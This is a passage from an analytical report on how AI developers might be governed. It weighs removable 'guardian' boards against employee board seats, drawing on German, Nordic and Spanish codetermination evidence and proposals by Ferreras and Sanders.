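Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom a supermajority of investors can dismiss, as Anthropic's original rules allowed. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent. Guardians who know they can be dismissed will push the company some way towards the mission but stop before they provoke nearly all its owners. A high threshold keeps a few angry investors from using the switch. When humanity really is in danger, they argue, most investors will not want to use it, or will fear how the public and the government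 would react.

They admit that guardians who fear dismissal are more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off when investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers, which is a possible source of bias.

### What the dispute cost Unilever

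Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period around the announcement. They acknowledge that the company published disappointing results at about the same time, but do not try to separate the two effects.

A footnote in the paper suggests that Unilever's financial results caused most of the loss. It cites a news report of 22 July 2021, three days after the announcement, about a fall of up to 6% in Unilever's share price. According to the report's headline, rising commodity prices had weakened the profit outlook. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall would be $9 billion, nearly the whole loss.

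Gioino gives a larger figure, a drop of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The cause is harder to identify over this longer period because there was other bad news, including Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter's source for the resignation of Unilever's chief executive is a Reuters article whose headline mentions the failed bid and Peltz's arrival, but not ice cream.

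Gioino puts the state divestments at almost $1 billion in total, which is under 0.7% of Unilever's value at the time. They seem less costly than that total suggests, because when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and the price need not fall much. The promised payments to human rights groups and almond farmers total at least $25 million over ten years.

The dispute hurt Unilever by bringing lawsuits and hostility from senators and by distracting managers for years. It may also have influenced the decision to separate the ice cream business. But the evidence does not support putting the loss at billions of dollars.

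### Too much power, or too little?

The second half of "double trouble" is better supported. The directors wanted to end sales in the settlements, but those sales now have a firmer legal basis. The directors did win money for Palestinian farmers and a promise of money for human rights groups, which someone who shared their broader aims might count as a partial success.

The directors' limited power helps explain the reversal. Their seats were secure, but their authority covered a narrow set of subjects and depended on managers who worked for Unilever. They couldn't control the wording of their own announcement or choose the chief executive, and they did not stop Unilever from transferring the Israeli rights.

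*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, draws nearly the opposite lesson to Fried and Reiter's. It identifies the main danger as an "unchecked parent corporation" that can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose, and its subtitle calls for "fiduciary-like obligations" to protect such subsidiaries. Since then, Magnum has cleared the board by changing its bylaws, and the court has found that the directors had no right to sue for the company. Both events strengthen the article's view.

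Fried and Reiter answer that everyone involved, including Unilever, behaved for more than four years as if nobody could remove the directors, and that the directors did their damage in those years. They also suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If the directors had expected to face a vote of the owners, they might have settled for less in 2021 and possibly kept more of what they had.

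It is debatable whether the directors were even pursuing the company's mission. Fried and Reiter argue that they were not, because the mission had historically covered matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and the company's articles call it "nonpartisan". But the same passage of the articles includes a promise to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities", and the power over trademark licences had no exception for politics. The parties settled that case in 2022, so the question never went to trial.

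### Three companies, and the foundations left out

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They treat the public crises at two of these companies as a warning to investors, but they do not claim that guardians will always fail. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate.

Counting companies also leaves out how long the arrangements lasted. Ben & Jerry's went twenty years without an open conflict, and if the directors' account of the Waterbury factory is right, the board changed at least one important decision in that time. Successes like this rarely reach the newspapers or the courts, so any list of well-known cases overrepresents failures.

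Many other companies have controllers whom investors cannot remove. The table shows how Fried and Reiter distinguish these companies from their three cases as of May 2026.

| Company | Who controls the mission or the board | Can investors remove them? | Conflict between mission and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Directors who elected one another | No | Sharp |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit whose directors elect one another | No | Sharp |
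| Anthropic | Trustees who choose their successors | Yes, by supermajority | Sharp |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | No | Slight |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | No | Slight |
| Bosch, Patagonia, Mozilla | Trusts or foundations | There are no outside investors | Does not arise between investors and guardians |

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is the strongest apparent counterexample. Its foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and other scientific and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that controlling the board achieves the first aim and that the others all need dividends. The foundation therefore wants roughly what other shareholders want. Hershey's trustees have an even clearer interest in profit, because the chocolate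 company's earnings pay for a school.

This distinction is sound, but it narrows the paper's conclusion. Novo Nordisk and Hershey show that a self-selecting controller can coexist with outside investors, so permanence alone does not cause the trouble. These examples are less useful to an AI developer, because neither foundation exists to stop its company from selling a profitable product. A closer comparison would be a tobacco company controlled by a health charity, but Fried and Reiter found no comparable case.

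The OpenAI Foundation falls somewhere between the two types. It owns about a quarter of the company, so it has money to distribute when the business does well, as at Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter expect this to make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit, which would reassure investors but make the directors weaker guardians.

### Would removable guardians guard anything?

A kill switch does the least harm when a danger is obvious, because investors would then support the guardians. But guardians matter most when the danger is uncertain and waiting is expensive. At OpenAI in 2023, investors pressed for Altman's return within days, although the directors had shown them no evidence either way. If the investors had been able to dismiss the directors, they would probably have done so at once. Fried and Reiter are confident that investors would hold back in a real emergency, but this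 assumes that investors could recognise one.

Ben & Jerry's had no agreed way to end the arrangement, so its owner devised one using bylaws and a code of conduct. This strengthens the case for an explicit removal rule, which would at least have settled in advance who could remove the directors and how.

Requiring a supermajority of investors to dismiss the board would not have protected Ben & Jerry's directors, however, because Unilever held all the shares and could have met any threshold. The rule works as Fried and Reiter intend only when ownership is spread among investors who might disagree. Anthropic, their preferred example, has also changed since they wrote. Its listing left outside investors unable to win a general vote against the founders.

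Fried and Reiter describe a much weaker version in OpenAI's charter. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. But the Foundation fills the empty seats and can appoint people with the same views, so they conclude the power has "little bite".

A better rule might combine a high threshold with a delay of some weeks, during which the guardians could publish their reasons. That would have helped OpenAI's directors only if they had been willing to explain themselves. Investors could still remove a board that was acting on personal politics, but not in the first days of a panic.

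Competition limits all of these designs. Fried and Reiter note that if a guardian stops a profitable project at one AI company, rivals without guardians can pursue it, and employees can leave to work on it elsewhere. They expect few companies to choose guardians voluntarily. Gioino reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati chose them when founding their AI companies after leaving OpenAI.

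## Worker directors in Germany and the Nordic countries

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had only a contract to protect them from the company's owner, but employees in Germany hold their board seats under statutes that an owner cannot rewrite. This system, called codetermination, has existed for more than seventy years and in enough companies for economists to compare firms with worker directors to similar firms without them.

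German stock corporations have two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also often has to approve large investments. Worker directors sit on the supervisory board.

### Who gets how many seats

The employees' share of the seats depends on the company's size and industry.

| Company | Employees' share of the supervisory board | Who wins if the two sides disagree |
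|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, except at some older stock corporations | Shareholders |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One-third | Shareholders, by two to one |
| More than 2,000 employees | One-half | Shareholders, through the chair's casting vote |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | The same number as shareholders | Whichever side wins over a neutral member |

The one-third rule comes from the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004). For companies with more than 2,000 employees, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) also sets the size of the board, normally at twelve seats for up to 10,000 employees, sixteen for up to 20,000 and twenty above that.

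OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Sam Altman. A German company of that size would have had to give employees a third of the board seats, or two on a board of six. Both laws exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue certain aims, including charitable, educational and scientific ones. A research laboratory funded by donations could probably claim the exemption, but a company selling AI services to millions of customers would find it much harder.

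### One vote on a board of twenty

Suppose a manufacturer's executives ask the supervisory board to approve closing a factory. The ten shareholder directors vote in favour and the ten employee directors vote against. The board then votes again. If the second vote is also tied, the chair may cast an extra vote, and the closure passes by 11 to 10.

The shareholder directors can make sure that the chair is one of their own. Electing a chair takes two-thirds of the board, or 14 of the 20 directors. If no candidate gets 14 votes, the shareholder directors choose the chair and the employee directors choose the vice-chair, who has no casting vote.

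Shareholders win this way only if their directors stay united. If one of them abstained, the employees would defeat the closure by 10 to 9. But the employees' side can split too. One of its ten seats must go to a member of the executive staff, and the executive staff nominate the candidates for it. If that director supported the closure, it would pass by 11 to 9 without a tie-breaking vote from the chair.

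Appointing or dismissing a top executive can take three ballots. The first requires two-thirds of the directors. If it fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to make a proposal, and the second ballot requires 11 of the 20 votes. The chair can break a tie only in the third ballot. OpenAI's directors removed Altman with a single vote. On a German board of this kind, employee directors who opposed such a dismissal could have forced an attempt at mediation and two more ballots, but they could not have stopped shareholder directors who all voted together.

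### Full equality in coal and steel

The oldest of the three laws, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951), gives employees the most power on the board. A coal or steel company covered by the act normally has a supervisory board of eleven, with five seats for shareholders and five for employees. The eleventh member can break ties, and cannot work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant economic interest in the company.

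The other ten directors nominate the eleventh, and the nominee needs the support of at least three directors from each side. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee proposes three candidates, and the shareholders' meeting normally has to choose one of them. The shareholders can reject all three, but they must give reasons, and a court can overrule them. They can fill the seat as they like only after a second list has also failed.

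This procedure would have suited the three-way board that DeepMind's founders wanted, because neither side can fill the deciding seat with an ally unless some of its opponents agree. The employee directors can also block the appointment of the labour director, the executive responsible for personnel. Companies under the 1976 law must also have a labour director, but their employee directors cannot block the appointment.

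### How employees choose directors, and what the directors owe them

In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, staff elect their directors directly. Works councils can propose candidates, and so can any group of 100 employees or a tenth of the electorate. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, each workplace normally elects roughly one delegate for every 90 eligible employees, and the delegates elect the directors. On a board of twenty, seven of the employees' ten seats go to people who work for the company and three go to representatives the unions nominate.

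Shareholders have no part in removing worker directors under Germany's 1976 law. Removal takes three-quarters of the votes of the delegates or employees who elected the director, and only the union that nominated a union representative can propose removing that person. The company must pay for the elections and may not punish a worker director for doing the job. Magnum changed the bylaws at Ben & Jerry's, but an owner cannot get around these rules that way.

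The 1951 law gives all directors the same rights and duties and forbids anyone to instruct them. Employees therefore cannot tell a worker director how to vote, though they can decline to re-elect one who disappoints them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) points out that worker directors legally owe their duty to the company, which may bring them closer to the shareholders' view than a union negotiator would be.

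Confidentiality also limits what worker directors can do for the workforce. Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires every supervisory director to keep confidential reports and discussions secret, from the workforce as well as the press. A worker director who learns that the company plans to replace a department with software may argue against the plan in the boardroom but may not warn the department. However, most worker directors also serve on a works council, and some have told researchers that what they learn on the board helps them there.

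### What works councils do

A works council represents the staff of a particular workplace, and employees can elect one wherever at least five people work. It shares decisions with the employer on working hours, leave schedules, the monitoring of staff and dismissal procedures. About 40% of German workers have one, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Pay is mostly a matter for unions and employers' associations, which negotiate minimum rates for whole industries.

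If a company wants software to assign shifts or score its call-centre staff, the works council can negotiate over how the software works. If the company wants to spend billions on developing AI, or to buy an AI company, the decision goes to the supervisory board. A works council often has more power over its own subjects than employee directors have on the board, because the employer needs the council's agreement, while shareholder directors can outvote employee directors.

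### Smaller shares on Nordic boards

Nordic companies usually have a single board, so worker directors help set strategy instead of supervising the people who set it. But they get fewer seats than in Germany, up to about a third of the board in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Employees gain the right to these seats at much smaller companies than in Germany, starting at 30 employees in Norway. In Sweden, local unions appoint the worker directors without a vote of the whole staff.

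Finland adopted worker representation late and in a weaker form. Its law, in force since 1991, lets staff and management at companies with at least 150 employees agree on any form of representation. If they cannot agree, employees may claim 20% of the seats, but the company decides whether those seats are on the board or in a management group. These representatives take no part in decisions on hiring, dismissing or paying managers, or on wages and strikes. In practice, most companies set up an advisory council.

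### A natural experiment in Germany

Large companies have more worker directors than small ones, but they also pay more and invest differently for many other reasons. Comparing companies with and without worker directors is therefore weak evidence of the directors' effect. In a study published in 2021, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a change in German law to get around this problem.

Until August 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, even if it had far fewer than 500 staff. Parliament then abolished the rule for new small corporations but kept it for existing ones, so two companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for decades. Economists compared corporations registered in the two years before the change with those registered in the two years after it. As a check, they made the same comparison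 among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They found no sign that founders had rushed or delayed registration because of the rule.

Worker directors made no measurable difference to pay. Companies with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more for comparable workers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the main estimates rule out a gain of more than about 4%. By comparison, American unions typically raise pay by 10% to 20%. The gap between high and low earners inside a company did not change either. A company that produced 10% more per employee paid about 0.7% more whether or not it had worker directors, so they did not help employees gain more from a company's success.

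Jäger and colleagues found that fixed assets per worker were roughly 55% to 80% higher in companies with worker directors. The margins of error are too wide to rely on the size of that gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the collapse in investment that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979. They warned that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up", taking its assets for themselves until investors refused to put in more money.

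In the first draft of their paper, in November 2019, Jäger and colleagues reported that worker directors reduced outsourcing. In the revised version, they used a different and smaller sample of companies and found an effect close to zero. They also found no clear difference in the share of staff in jobs that firms often contract out, such as cleaning, catering and security.

Most of the companies in the study were small and unlisted, and none had to give workers more than a third of its board seats unless it grew very large. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when employees hold half the seats at a global corporation.

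### Finland and Norway

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish companies that had more than 150 employees before the 1991 law with smaller ones, and followed both groups through the reform. Output per worker rose by about 7% more in the larger companies. The annual chance that a worker would lose a job and not move straight to another fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. Pay rose by about 2%, a result of borderline statistical significance, and the gains went mainly to lower earners. Sick leave and profit margins did not change, and employees were no less likely to leave for other jobs.

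Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect on layoffs might be smaller in ordinary years. These gains were the most favourable in this group of studies, although Finland's system gave worker representatives the least formal power. In surveys and interviews, the Finnish representatives said they saw their job as improving communication and did not believe they had direct power over decisions. Managers who explain bad news early, and hear from staff how to cut costs, may find alternatives to layoffs.

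The Norwegian study helps explain why people often believe worker directors raise pay. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used records on about 1.5 million workers from 2004 to 2014. Workers who moved to a company with worker directors gained 4% in pay compared with colleagues who moved between companies without them. Workers who moved the other way lost 3%. Pay also fell less in bad times at companies with worker directors, by 0.2% when a company's value added fell by 10%, compared with 0.9% at other companies.

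But the seats did not cause these advantages. The share of companies with worker directors jumps at the size where Norwegian employees gain the right to representation, but wages do not. Pay also kept to its earlier trend in the years after a company first admitted worker directors. Companies that have them tend to be larger and more unionised, and the benefits disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for these differences. They conclude that working for such a company is good for employees, but that a law requiring other companies to add worker directors would not help their staff.

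### An older finding of lower share prices

In *Class Struggle Inside the Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2002) found that the stock market valued German companies whose employees held half the board seats 26% lower than those whose employees held a third. They argued that employees used their seats to take more of the company's surplus and protect jobs at the shareholders' expense. The study appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*.

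This result does not flatly contradict the later work, which mostly concerns smaller companies and weaker representation, but it is less secure as evidence of cause and effect. Workers' share of board seats rises from a third to a half when a company passes 2,000 employees, and boards influence how many people a company employs. A firm that keeps more staff than it needs might have both a low share price and more worker directors, even if those directors have no effect on the price. Blandhol and colleagues note that Gorton and Schmid found no significant rise in average wages from the extra seats, so if employees were taking money from shareholders, it was mainly in some form other than pay.

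The coal and steel law is a rare case of stronger representation. In a 1981 study cited by Jäger and colleagues, the economist Jan Svejnar estimated that the law raised wages in those industries by about 6%. He had only industry averages, so something else about coal and steel could explain the increase. But the result is what one would expect if worker directors need more than a minority of votes to affect pay.

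### Why the effects are so small

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) offers three explanations for why worker directors have limited effects. First, the laws give employees little authority, since shareholders can almost always outvote them. Second, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. Third, unions, labour law and industry-wide pay deals may already deal with the problems a worker director would otherwise raise.

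The evidence supports the first explanation best. If industry-wide pay deals were hiding the influence of worker directors, that influence should show up in industries where fewer companies follow such deals, but in the German study it did not. If good relations between staff and managers left worker directors with little to do, they should matter more in a country with bitter industrial disputes. But Jäger and Schoefer report that a recent study of France, which gave employees of large companies board seats in 2015, found similarly small effects. However, a supervisory board does not set wages, so even a powerful worker director might have little effect on them.

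By most accounts, German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously. Executives may drop or soften plans that worker directors dislike before any vote, in which case worker directors have more influence than the votes show. Or worker directors may go along with decisions they know they cannot stop. Voting records alone cannot show which is more common. The Finnish results suggest that people without a decisive vote can still change what a company does, as long as managers listen to them.

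### Do worker directors protect anyone else?

Labour economists naturally study how worker directors affect wages, jobs and investment. For the board of an AI developer, the more important question is whether these directors would object to harm to people outside the company. An expert committee appointed by Spain's government, which in 2026 proposed worker seats on the boards of all but the smallest companies, thinks they would. It argues in *Towards a Right to Shape AI* that worker representatives are more likely than shareholders to prioritise the long-term health of the environment.

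This makes some sense. Employees live near the factory and breathe the same air as its neighbours, while a shareholder may live on another continent. Employees also often know about a danger before the directors do. But a worker director needs the votes of people whose jobs may depend on the harmful product. Those people also want different things, which Henry Hansmann regards as a basic weakness of giving employees control. The German, Finnish and Norwegian studies cannot settle the matter because they measured only what happened to workers and companies.

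Volkswagen is the hardest case for optimists about worker directors. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the carmaker of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. According to the facts agreed in its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, the scheme began in about 2006, when managers in engine development realised that their new diesel could not meet American limits.

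Employees had as much power at Volkswagen as at almost any company in the world. They held ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board. A special law on Volkswagen also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a plant, so seven directors can block either. When the scandal broke, the board's acting chair was Berthold Huber, a former leader of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Eleven years earlier, as a worker director at Siemens, he had told a newspaper that the purpose of codetermination was "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations" (quoted in Jäger and colleagues).

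There is no public evidence that the employee directors knew about the software, and the shareholder directors also failed to stop it. The case therefore doesn't show that worker directors are worse guardians than others, only that half the seats and a strong union were not enough to stop the fraud at Volkswagen. The board depended on executives for information, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The fraud came to light because researchers in West Virginia measured the exhaust of cars on the road, and American regulators then demanded an explanation.

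Some of the employees who elected Volkswagen's worker directors knew about the emissions fraud, since engineers had written and refined the software. In principle, worker directors have a source of information that other directors lack. But an engineer who reported the fraud would have put a profitable product and colleagues' jobs at risk, and the worker directors' strongest powers were over where factories were located. Worker directors can also be too close to management. In 2007 a German court convicted Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former head of personnel, over illegal payments to the leader of the works council, who also sat on the supervisory board.

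An AI developer's staff might behave differently from Volkswagen's. Many care about the company's mission and can find other work more easily than a car worker can, though they may also own valuable shares. The Volkswagen case is a reason to be wary of relying on employees' interests to match the public's, but it is not conclusive evidence of how employees with these motives would vote.

### AI decisions at companies with worker directors

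Employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board of SAP, Germany's largest software company. In January 2024 SAP announced a restructuring that would affect about 8,000 jobs as the company concentrated on AI, and said it would rely mainly on voluntary departures and retraining. Employee directors would probably favour this softer approach, but SAP's works council and labour law also encourage such plans, and many German employers without employee directors do the same. Supervisory boards deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employee directors changed anything.

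The evidence is better on what happens when a company consults its workers about an AI system that will manage them. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports an experiment for the OECD at three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated system for managing staff by algorithm, which the researchers could alter in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. The participants agreed on a design that, in their view, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

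The experiment was a simulation at three firms, and the participants themselves judged the productivity gains. Milanez calls for larger studies in other industries and countries. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) are less careful in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, which cites the experiment as finding that consultation preserved productivity and improved jobs, as if the firms had actually used the system.

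The experiment also concerned consultation rather than board seats. Its participants redesigned a tool for the shop floor, which is ordinary works council business, and nobody voted on the company's strategy or executives. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that even consultation gives workers little influence if managers begin it just before installing a system, and they want unions to bargain over the design from the start. A 2021 law gave German works councils one advantage in such talks, the right to call in an outside expert whenever their employer plans to introduce AI. That right covers the systems the company's own workers will use, so it gives the councils no say over an AI model that the company sells to others.

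## Proposals for employee seats at AI developers

An expert committee appointed by Spain's government wants employees to have a say in the AI systems their employer sells as well as the ones they use at work. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, convened the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work in February 2025 to study Article 129.2 of the Spanish Constitution, which promises workers a voice in companies and a share in owning them. The committee's report, *Two Promises to Those Who Work* (2026), concluded that no effective law delivers either promise. It proposed that employees own at least 2% of their company's shares and elect a large part of its board.

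### The Spanish committee's plan

Companies with 50 to 1,000 employees would have to give a third of their board seats to directors elected by the workforce, and companies with more than 1,000 employees would have to give them half. These directors would have the same rights and duties as other directors, including access to strategic information and places on committees.

The committee cites Germany as its precedent for giving employees half of board seats. It wants "full parity", as in Germany's coal and steel law, rather than the weaker form at most large German companies. Its proposal would therefore extend a rule that Germany limits to a few industries to all of them. The coal and steel law also provides for a neutral member, without whom an evenly split board could deadlock.

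Alternatively, a company could use a collective agreement to give its works council a vote equal to the board's, while leaving the board itself unchanged.

The committee would also let works councils approve or veto AI systems that affect staff, such as recruitment software and tools that monitor productivity. In multinational companies, the decision would need a majority of both the board and the European Works Council, a body of employee delegates from several countries. The company would pay for two experts a year to advise the delegates, including an AI specialist.

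At an AI developer, this right might reach further than elsewhere. If a developer wanted its own programmers to use a new model, it would be introducing an AI system into the workplace. The works council could refuse to allow this, even though it would have no say over the model's sale to customers.

Counting only employees would leave out many of the people who make AI systems work. Developers rely on data labellers, who tag images or rate a chatbot's answers, and often hire them through contractors in poorer countries. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work wants companies to identify these workers publicly, as a step towards including them in the electorate. It argues that people who produce data for AI systems without pay should count too.

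The result would depend heavily on how the law weighted part-time work. Suppose a developer had 4,000 full-time employees and 20,000 labellers who each worked a quarter of full-time hours. The labellers would cast 83% of the votes if each person had one vote, and 56% if votes were proportional to hours. The committee calls proportionality critical but does not specify a formula. It also admits that identifying these workers across borders would be "immensely difficult", and expects companies that depend on outsourcing to resist.

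Spain has not adopted the plan. The summary in *Deux promesses à celles et ceux qui travaillent* (Ferreras, Adams-Prassl and colleagues, 2026) carries a notice that it does not represent the ministry's official position. The ministry opened talks with unions, but employers' associations stayed away from the first meeting, according to ARA's *Isabelle Ferreras* (2026). In June, Bruno Estrada was still calling for a law in *Una ley de participación de los trabajadores en la empresa, ¡ya!* (2026). Several other labour reforms backed by Díaz's party were also awaiting approval less than two weeks before the 29 November general election, according to Murcia's *Las medidas laborales que el PSOE lleva al 29N* (2026).

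### Two chambers that must both agree

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, chaired the committee. She began in the early 2000s by studying supermarket cashiers, according to Prospect's *A new model for workplace democracy* (2025). Many could have lived on state aid, and pay was only one of their reasons for working. Ferreras concluded that people form their ideas of justice largely at work, where they have no say in the decisions that govern them.

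She calls workers "labour investors" because they put their effort and their physical and mental health into a company, which could not exist without them. In her view, this gives them as strong a claim to govern it as the people who put in money. The usual objection is that employees receive a fixed wage, while shareholders bear the risk because they get only what is left over. But employees bear risk too, and since most have only one job, they can't spread it as shareholders can by investing in hundreds of companies.

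Ferreras's own design goes beyond board seats by adding a chamber of elected workers alongside the shareholders' board. The two bodies would choose the top managers together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She compares today's company to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons.

The Spanish thresholds and the two-chamber design would affect Anthropic's board differently. Spanish law would not bind Anthropic, a Delaware company, but under the same rule its employees would hold half the seats because it has well over 1,000 of them. Seven employee directors would join the trust's four and the founders' three on a board of fourteen, reducing the trust's share from 57% to 29%. The trust's directors would need the votes of at least four employee directors to dismiss the chief executive if the founders' three voted against it. The founders' directors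 could overrule the trust's with the votes of five employee directors.

Under Ferreras's two-chamber design, the board would keep its seven members and the employees would vote separately. The trust's four directors would still be a majority of the board, so they could block a plan that both the founders and the employees supported, which they could not do on a mixed board of fourteen. Ferreras's design is therefore the safer choice for anyone who wants to preserve Anthropic's trust, though the trust would need the employees' consent to act.

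That consent matters because a veto preserves whatever happens when nobody acts. If a company needs both chambers' approval to release a model, either chamber can block the release. But if managers may release it unless both chambers object, employees who want the launch can ensure it goes ahead by refusing to object.

Rivers reports in *AI-Enabled Democracy and Corporate Demoratization* that Ferreras used Sam Altman's OpenAI as her case study at an Oxford workshop in June 2024. Under her design, OpenAI's employees could have vetoed Altman's dismissal as chief executive, and nearly all of them wanted him back. A veto would have spared the company a threat of mass resignation, and Altman would probably still have kept his job.

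### The argument from AI safety

In February 2025, Ferreras made her case for applying the idea to AI safety in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*. She starts from the premise that AI changes constantly and that the people who build it learn about its capabilities and dangers long before regulators do. As a result, she argues, governments tend either to write rules that are too heavy or to let companies shape weak ones.

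Ferreras contrasts AI with cars. A car has a specific use, and a regulator can choose among a few known protections, such as seat belts. AI developers keep revising both what they are trying to make and how they make it. She concludes that the company has to apply ethical judgment each time it makes a decision. She wants that judgment to come from the employees, because they know the most, and she insists that they need enough votes to change the outcome.

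Ferreras's argument is strongest on information. It is weaker on the law, because she writes as if managers' only stated duty were to maximise shareholder value. That was not true of Anthropic, which was already a public benefit corporation. She also calls outside regulation "unhelpful at best and counterproductive at worst", but later in 2025 two attorneys general obtained binding safety terms from OpenAI without a seat on its board.

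At the Oxford workshop, the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that treating companies as political bodies might be a form of "defeatist left-wing politics" and part of the reason governments seem so weak. Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, pointed to a retirement village with a hierarchical but benevolent management and doubted that every company should meet the same democratic standard. An AI developer seems a better candidate for democratic governance than a retirement village because its products affect millions of outsiders, but employee seats would not give those outsiders a vote.

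Ferreras also relies on an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. But they also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives, and they asked for openness and protection rather than votes. Ferreras could reply that no AI developer had tried giving employees a veto.

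### The Westminster conference

The campaign for employee power inside AI developers reached the British Parliament on 20 November 2026. Democratic Intelligence's *AI*, the event's programme, announced an invitation-only conference on "governance and worker voice inside frontier AI labs", with 100 places for policymakers, laboratory staff, unions and scholars. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, hosted it. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy convened it, with support from the University of Louvain and Belgium's public research fund.

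The programme had four sessions. The opening session was due to include John Chadfield, who organises technology workers for Britain's Communication Workers Union, and Christopher Knutsen, a former research programme manager at Google DeepMind. Later speakers included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and Nayla Yazbeck Glaise, president of Eurocadres, which represents professional and managerial staff in Europe. Díaz was due to speak on a public pledge in the closing session, which Ferreras and Kidron were to chair.

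Many of the people behind the event already supported the idea. Ferreras co-founded Democratic Intelligence, which coordinated the event, and Díaz had commissioned the Spanish report. A pledge that more than 70 employers signed at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 gives some sense of what such documents usually contain. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) lists bargaining with unions, training, and better labour standards in the AI supply chain among the commitments. None of these requires an employer to give workers a vote on its board.

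### Forty-five per cent of the board

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that workers elect 45% of the board at large companies, a similar share, but in response to job losses from AI and automation. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee published a report on these losses, which estimated, with help from ChatGPT, that nearly 100 million American jobs could disappear within ten years. Sanders's other remedies included a 32-hour working week and a tax on automation.

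On a board of twenty, employees would elect nine directors and shareholders eleven. The shareholders' directors would win any vote in which they stayed united, without needing a casting vote, and would still win if one of them abstained. A board of seven would have three employee directors and four others.

Sanders's rule would apply across the economy, not only to AI developers, so it is better suited to protecting workers whom AI might replace. For example, an insurer's call-centre staff would elect directors at the company deciding whether to replace them. Evidence from Germany and the Nordic countries gives little reason to expect large effects from a minority of seats, but those directors would at least answer to the people whose jobs were at risk.

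British unions have also concentrated on employers that adopt AI. In July, the TUC (2026), Britain's union federation, argued for a "meaningful worker voice" in how companies introduce AI. It has previously campaigned for worker directors to hold a third of board seats at companies with at least 250 employees.

Unions have reason to be cautious about board seats, because a director who depends on one company's staff may put that company ahead of workers elsewhere. For this reason, the Spanish committee wants worker directors to belong to established unions, and it insists that they supplement industry-wide bargaining rather than replace it. That safeguard would be hard to reproduce at American AI developers, where most researchers have no union.

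### Extra votes at Ginkgo Bioworks

Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that engineers microbes and other cells, gave its employees extra voting power through their shares. When it listed on the stock market in 2021, ordinary investors received one vote per share, while shares held by employees could carry ten. Technology companies usually reserve such shares for founders, but Ginkgo extended them to all current and future employees. It told investors that this would help preserve the long-term outlook of a founder-led company.

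Employees with a small stake can control a company if their shares carry ten votes each. If they own 10% of the shares and outsiders own the rest at one vote per share, employees cast 100 votes for every 90 from outsiders. But a founder with millions of these shares has far more votes than a laboratory technician, whereas a works council or an elected chamber would give each of them one vote.

Ginkgo's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by August 2024, when the company merged every forty shares into one to raise the share price. It also cut about a third of its staff that year. The extra votes remained after the shares were merged, but they had not protected employees' jobs or savings. Shareholders do not normally vote on redundancies, and an employee whose job and investments both depend on one company has good reason to support whatever managers say will save it.

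### Can laboratory employees stand for the public?

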